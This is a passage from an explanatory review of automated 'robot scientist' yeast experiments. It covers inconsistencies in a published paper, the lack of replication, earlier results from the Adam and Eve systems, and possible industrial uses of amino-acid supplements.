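Six of the nine hypotheses did not come out as predicted, and the paper and the database include all six. This makes it less likely that the group published only its successes, although it does not report whether it started and abandoned other experiments.

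### Inconsistencies in the paper

The paper passed peer review, but several inconsistencies remain in the published version:

| Subject | In one place | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 3, resistance | Summary table: predicted to rise, but fell | Text: predicted to fall, but rose |
| Hypothesis 4, glutamine in cells | Summary table: rose | Text: no significant rise |
| Hypothesis 8, aminoadipate in cells | Summary table: fell | Text: results confirm the hypothesis |
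| Hypothesis 9, resistance | Summary table: inconclusive | Text: inconsistent with the hypothesis |
| Source of the refinement data | Text: hypothesis 3 | Table note and a caption: hypothesis 4 |
| Cultures per condition | "Up to 10" | "A minimum of 10" |
| Choice of hypotheses | The top one for each amino acid | Five of the 16 amino acids |

The journal paper and the thesis also disagree about which amino acid was the control for hypothesis 3.

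The two descriptions of the number of cultures are compatible, because the number of measurements fits exactly ten cultures per group, which satisfies both. However, some groups may have had fewer than ten growth curves left after the software removed outliers.

The entry for aminoadipate matters most, because the hypothesis was about aminoadipate inside the cell. The other conflicts look like writing or labelling errors, and none affects the growth results for arginine with caffeine or glutamate with spermine. The group stores its results in a machine-readable database, so readers should be able to check the signs there.

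### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication, reanalysis or detailed outside criticism of the yeast findings. Sciety, which collects public reviews of preprints, shows none for *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*. The university's announcement, by Wik, quotes only Tiukova and King, who both co-wrote the study. The journal version is less than six months old, so the lack of a replication is not surprising.

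The announcement's headline goes too far in crediting the AI scientist with validating its discoveries. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that run physical experiments, distinguishes valid experiments from confirmed claims. In its framework, an experiment's record supports a candidate claim, which then needs fresh, independent confirmation. The three main findings are still candidate claims by that standard.

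Tiukova also says in the announcement that the system can "iteratively refine its understanding based on new evidence". In the study, the system did this once, which led to the aminoadipate finding, the weakest of the main findings.

Xu and colleagues distinguish between confirming a result by repeating the test and confirming it with a different kind of physical measurement. For arginine and caffeine, a laboratory could do both by making fresh stock solutions, running the plate again on several days, and counting the cells as well as measuring cloudiness. This would not require an AI system or a robot, the chemicals are cheap and common, and each run takes 20 hours.

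## What do the findings add to yeast biology?

The findings add at least twelve measured interactions between nutrients and stressors, including those from the negative controls. None of the experiments established a mechanism, a gene's function or a new chemical reaction.

Caffeine slows yeast growth, and arginine strengthens that effect. This finding can be useful even without a known mechanism, because a full account of how caffeine slows growth would have to explain it.

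### How much of yeast is still unknown?

Bjurström, Gower and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* that about 880 of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes, or 15%, remain uncharacterised. The nutrient experiments could not reduce that number, because they all used the same strain.

The gap in metabolism is larger. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Systematically exploring yeast metabolism through retrobiosynthesis and deep learning* that existing models leave out more than 90% of yeast's metabolites. They used software to predict the missing reactions and built a model with 16,244 metabolites and 59,865 reactions, most of which are untested predictions. They confirmed experimentally that two genes encode enzymes that convert geraniol, a rose-scented compound, into the related compound geranial.

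This gap also limited what the Chalmers system could discover. Brunnsåker and colleagues used Yeast9, one of the existing models, to choose which compounds to identify by mass spectrometry. The refinement step could therefore select aminoadipate, which is in textbooks, but not a compound missing from Yeast9, even one that better explained resistance to formic acid.

### Adam and the enzyme that makes aminoadipate

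King's first robot scientist, Adam, was instead used to find which gene contains the instructions for a particular enzyme. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the method. Software listed enzymes that yeast was known to have but whose genes nobody had identified. It found genes for the same enzymes in other organisms, then searched for similar sequences in yeast. Each match gave a hypothesis about which yeast gene was responsible for the enzyme.

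To test a match between a gene and an enzyme, Adam grew ordinary yeast and a strain without the gene, each with and without a chemical from a nearby step in metabolism. If the chemical affected the two strains differently, that supported the hypothesis. Such a difference is also an interaction, but between a gene and a nutrient. Because each hypothesis specified an enzyme, researchers could check it by other means.

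King's group reported in 2009 that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. People then verified three of the conclusions with their own experiments and found support for six more in earlier research.

The three hypotheses that people checked by hand all concerned the enzyme that makes aminoadipate from 2-oxoadipate. The *Supporting Online Material* for the 2009 results describes the work. Adam's database contained only one gene for this enzyme, from the rat, and three yeast genes resembled it: YER152C, YJL060W and YGL202W (ARO8). Adam grew strains with these genes deleted on lysine, aminoadipate or saccharopine, and the results fitted all three hypotheses. The KEGG database already linked ARO8 to the enzyme, so that match was not new.

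The researchers then deleted the genes in pairs:

| Missing genes | Result |
|---|---|
| ARO8 and YER152C | Added metabolites changed growth more than in either single-deletion strain |
| YJL060W and YER152C | Much like the strain without YJL060W alone |
| ARO8 and YJL060W | Cells died |

The group concluded that ARO8 and YJL060W both encode the enzyme that makes aminoadipate and that YER152C probably does, but the evidence is mixed. Deleting YER152C made little difference in cells that already lacked YJL060W. Cells lacking both ARO8 and YJL060W died, which shows that the two genes share some vital function, but that function may not be making aminoadipate. Enzymes of this type often work on several molecules, and cells whose only defect is that they cannot make lysine survive if they are fed some.

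In 2014, Jastrzębowska and Gabriel still listed Aro8 and Yer152c as uncertain and left out YJL060W.

Adam also linked the gene YIL033C to glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down glutamine, but this was probably wrong. The growth data looked convincing, because all 11 chemicals that should have affected the deletion strain did so. But as with caffeine and TORC1, another mechanism could explain the same growth pattern. Other researchers had good evidence that YIL033C helps to control a kinase, and Adam's model of metabolism did not include such controls.

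### From the diauxic shift to a single gene

The diauxic shift is yeast's switch from fermenting glucose to respiring the ethanol it has made. In *Closed-loop cycles of experiment design, execution, and learning accelerate systems biology model*, Coutant, Roper and colleagues (2019) used software and Eve to improve a computer model of how yeast controls this shift.

The researchers ran three partly automated cycles. In the first, they improved the model with existing data. In the second, Eve grew 80 deletion strains that software had chosen as informative and 80 that it had picked at random from known regulatory genes. The researchers used each set to make a revised model, and both revised models predicted the growth of 281 test strains better than the earlier model had. In the third cycle, Eve grew the 81 strains on which the two revised models disagreed most, and the model based on the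 chosen strains predicted their growth better.

That model had 298 genes instead of 206, and 1,760 links between genes instead of 712. The growth tests support the model as a whole, but they cannot show that each of the 1,048 additional links is real, because a wrong link may not make the predictions much worse if the others are good enough.

The group later used the model to choose ten genes for closer study, as Brunnsåker describes in the thesis. One was YGR067C, whose function was unknown, and Bjurström and colleagues have now studied it in more detail. They predicted that deleting it would disrupt the genes for respiration, because its protein resembles Adr1, which switches those genes on.

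Eve grew the deletion strain and ordinary yeast, and the researchers measured gene activity and metabolites after 12 and 24 hours. At 12 hours, when the cells were meant to be living on glucose, several groups of respiration genes were less active in the deletion strain. Bjurström and colleagues propose that YGR067C normally switches on genes for using ethanol before the cells shift from glucose to ethanol. The deletion strain also grew faster than ordinary yeast, which they had not predicted. It doubled about every 92 minutes, compared with 103 minutes for ordinary yeast.

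The researchers did not measure glucose or ethanol, so the two strains may have been at different growth stages when sampled. This probably doesn't explain the main result, because a faster-growing strain should run out of glucose sooner and switch on its respiration genes earlier, which is the opposite of what they saw.

A more serious gap is that Bjurström and colleagues did not put the gene back or repeat the deletion in fresh yeast. A strain from a deletion collection can carry other mutations, and one of those might have caused the changes, so the researchers call the causal link "provisional". Even so, they have evidence about which genes changed inside the cell, which the nutrient experiments lack.

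### Did inositol protect yeast from salt?

The earlier Chalmers result most like the new ones concerns inositol and salt. In *Ontology-based box embeddings and knowledge graphs for predicting phenotypic traits in Saccharomyces*, Kronström, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how well yeast grows without particular pairs of genes. They then looked for pairs of traits that mattered together in its predictions. One pair was inositol use and resistance to sodium chloride (table salt). This pairing suggested that the two would interact, but not whether inositol would help or harm.

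An extended version of the study, *Graph Neural Network based Hierarchy-Aware Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs* (2026), gives the full results. The robots grew six to eight cultures under each condition, using a strain that cannot make its own inositol because it lacks the gene INO1. The table shows growth as the area under the curve, in thousands of units, calculated from the published coefficients.

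| Inositol | No salt | 0.3 M salt | 0.6 M salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 mM | 97.3 | 87.8 | 66.7 |
| 0.05 mM | 85.5 | 89.1 | 75.8 |
| 0.25 mM | 82.7 | 86.6 | 74.8 |

The interaction was statistically significant at the higher salt dose (p = 0.027 for 0.05 mM inositol and p = 0.021 for 0.25 mM). The group describes this as a rescue, but part of the interaction arises because extra inositol lowered growth in yeast without salt (first column).

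In 0.6 M salt, raising inositol from 0.01 to 0.05 mM increased growth by 9.1 units, or about 14%. The published confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 13 units, so this improvement could be due to chance. Raising the dose to 0.25 mM brought no further gain. As with aminoadipate, the evidence for an interaction is stronger than the evidence that the supplement helps stressed yeast.

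The choice of strain made the result easier to interpret, because all the inositol in the cells came from the medium. Ordinary yeast makes its own inositol, so it might respond differently.

### Could the results help industry?

Three of the stressors that Brunnsåker and colleagues tested are familiar problems in fermentation, though they do not propose industrial uses for their findings. Producers who make ethanol from straw or wood first break the material down, often with heat and acid. This releases acetic acid and turns some of the sugar into formic acid, and both acids slow the yeast. Other producers ferment very concentrated sugar to get more ethanol from each tank, which puts the yeast under the same kind of stress as 30% sucrose.

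Aminoadipate would be useful only if it made yeast grow better in formic acid, which is unlikely at most doses because aminoadipate is itself toxic. It would also have to be better than the simpler remedy of adding a cheap base to make the liquid less acidic, so a fair comparison would keep the pH the same with and without aminoadipate.

Plant extracts contain a mixture of acids, which is another problem. Glutamate made formic acid less harmful in the Chalmers experiments, while glutamine and leucine made acetic acid more harmful. A supplement that helps against one acid might make the other more harmful, so researchers would need to test aminoadipate in real plant extracts. Cost is also a concern, because aminoadipate is a specialist laboratory chemical and a dose of 10 mM is 1.6 grams per litre, or about 160 kilograms in a 100,000-litre tank.

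If aminoadipate itself protects cells, engineers might do better to modify the yeast to store more of its own. Deleting LYS2 would keep the extra aminoadipate from poisoning the cells, but the yeast would then need a supply of lysine.

Lysine is a more promising supplement than aminoadipate for high-sugar fermentation. It is much less toxic, its measured effect was larger, and manufacturers already produce it in bulk for animal feed. A 10 mM dose would add only about 1.5 grams per litre to a liquid with 300 grams of sugar per litre.

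The first test should use an industrial medium such as grape juice, molasses or grain mash. These already contain amino acids, so the yeast may have all the lysine it can use, whereas the Chalmers medium had none. Researchers should also measure ethanol as well as growth. Sugar that becomes new yeast cells does not become ethanol, so extra growth is valuable only if the yeast uses up the sugar faster or leaves less of it behind. The benefit would also have to last as ethanol builds up, because yeast late in a fermentation faces a different stress from the one in the sucrose experiment.

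### A database that others can search

Biologists who doubt the group's interpretations may still find its graph database useful. The database stores facts as links between things. For hypothesis 1, the links run from "less arginine" to "more caffeine resistance", then to the experimental plan, the cultures, and their growth and metabolite measurements. A researcher can start anywhere in this chain and follow it in either direction.

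The database builds on *Genesis-DB*, an earlier system for robot laboratories. It uses standard identifiers from public vocabularies, such as the ChEBI dictionary's identifier for caffeine, so the results are easier to combine with other data. A researcher studying formic acid could retrieve all the cultures that received it, from both the glutamate and aminoadipate experiments, without working out which files belong together.

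The 21 nutrient mixtures and eight treatments (counting "no stressor" as a treatment) could form 168 combinations, of which the robots tested 52. Some of the other 116 may be worth testing. Lysine with salt, for example, would be one way to follow up the sucrose result.

The *Yeast knowledge graphs database* is much larger than the Chalmers database, with 3,432,749 relationships that a language model extracted from 84,427 publications on brewer's yeast, or about 41 per publication. It is far better for finding out what people have written about a gene. The Chalmers database is better for reanalysis because it links each claim to measurements and includes predictions that failed, with results few papers would report, such as arginine making little difference to lithium-treated yeast.

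Searching the Chalmers database requires a specialist query language called SPARQL. Other laboratories could add results, but new kinds of experiment would need new files to translate the data into the database's format. The group did not formally evaluate the terms it added to the standard vocabulary for yeast traits, so these terms may not suit other laboratories' experiments.

King's group has long argued that robots make this kind of record-keeping easier. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* describes detailed records as a natural by-product of how robot scientists work. The group published 366 megabytes of Adam's records, covering more than 10,000 units of research, and later reused the data to study how added metabolites affect ordinary yeast.

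Those records could also help with the aminoadipate question. Adam's standard design had 24 cultures of ordinary yeast with each added chemical and 24 without it, and aminoadipate was one of the chemicals. If the dose was similar to the one in the new study, the old growth curves could give a separate estimate of how toxic aminoadipate is by itself. The estimate would be rough because the strains and media differ, but it would require no new experiments.
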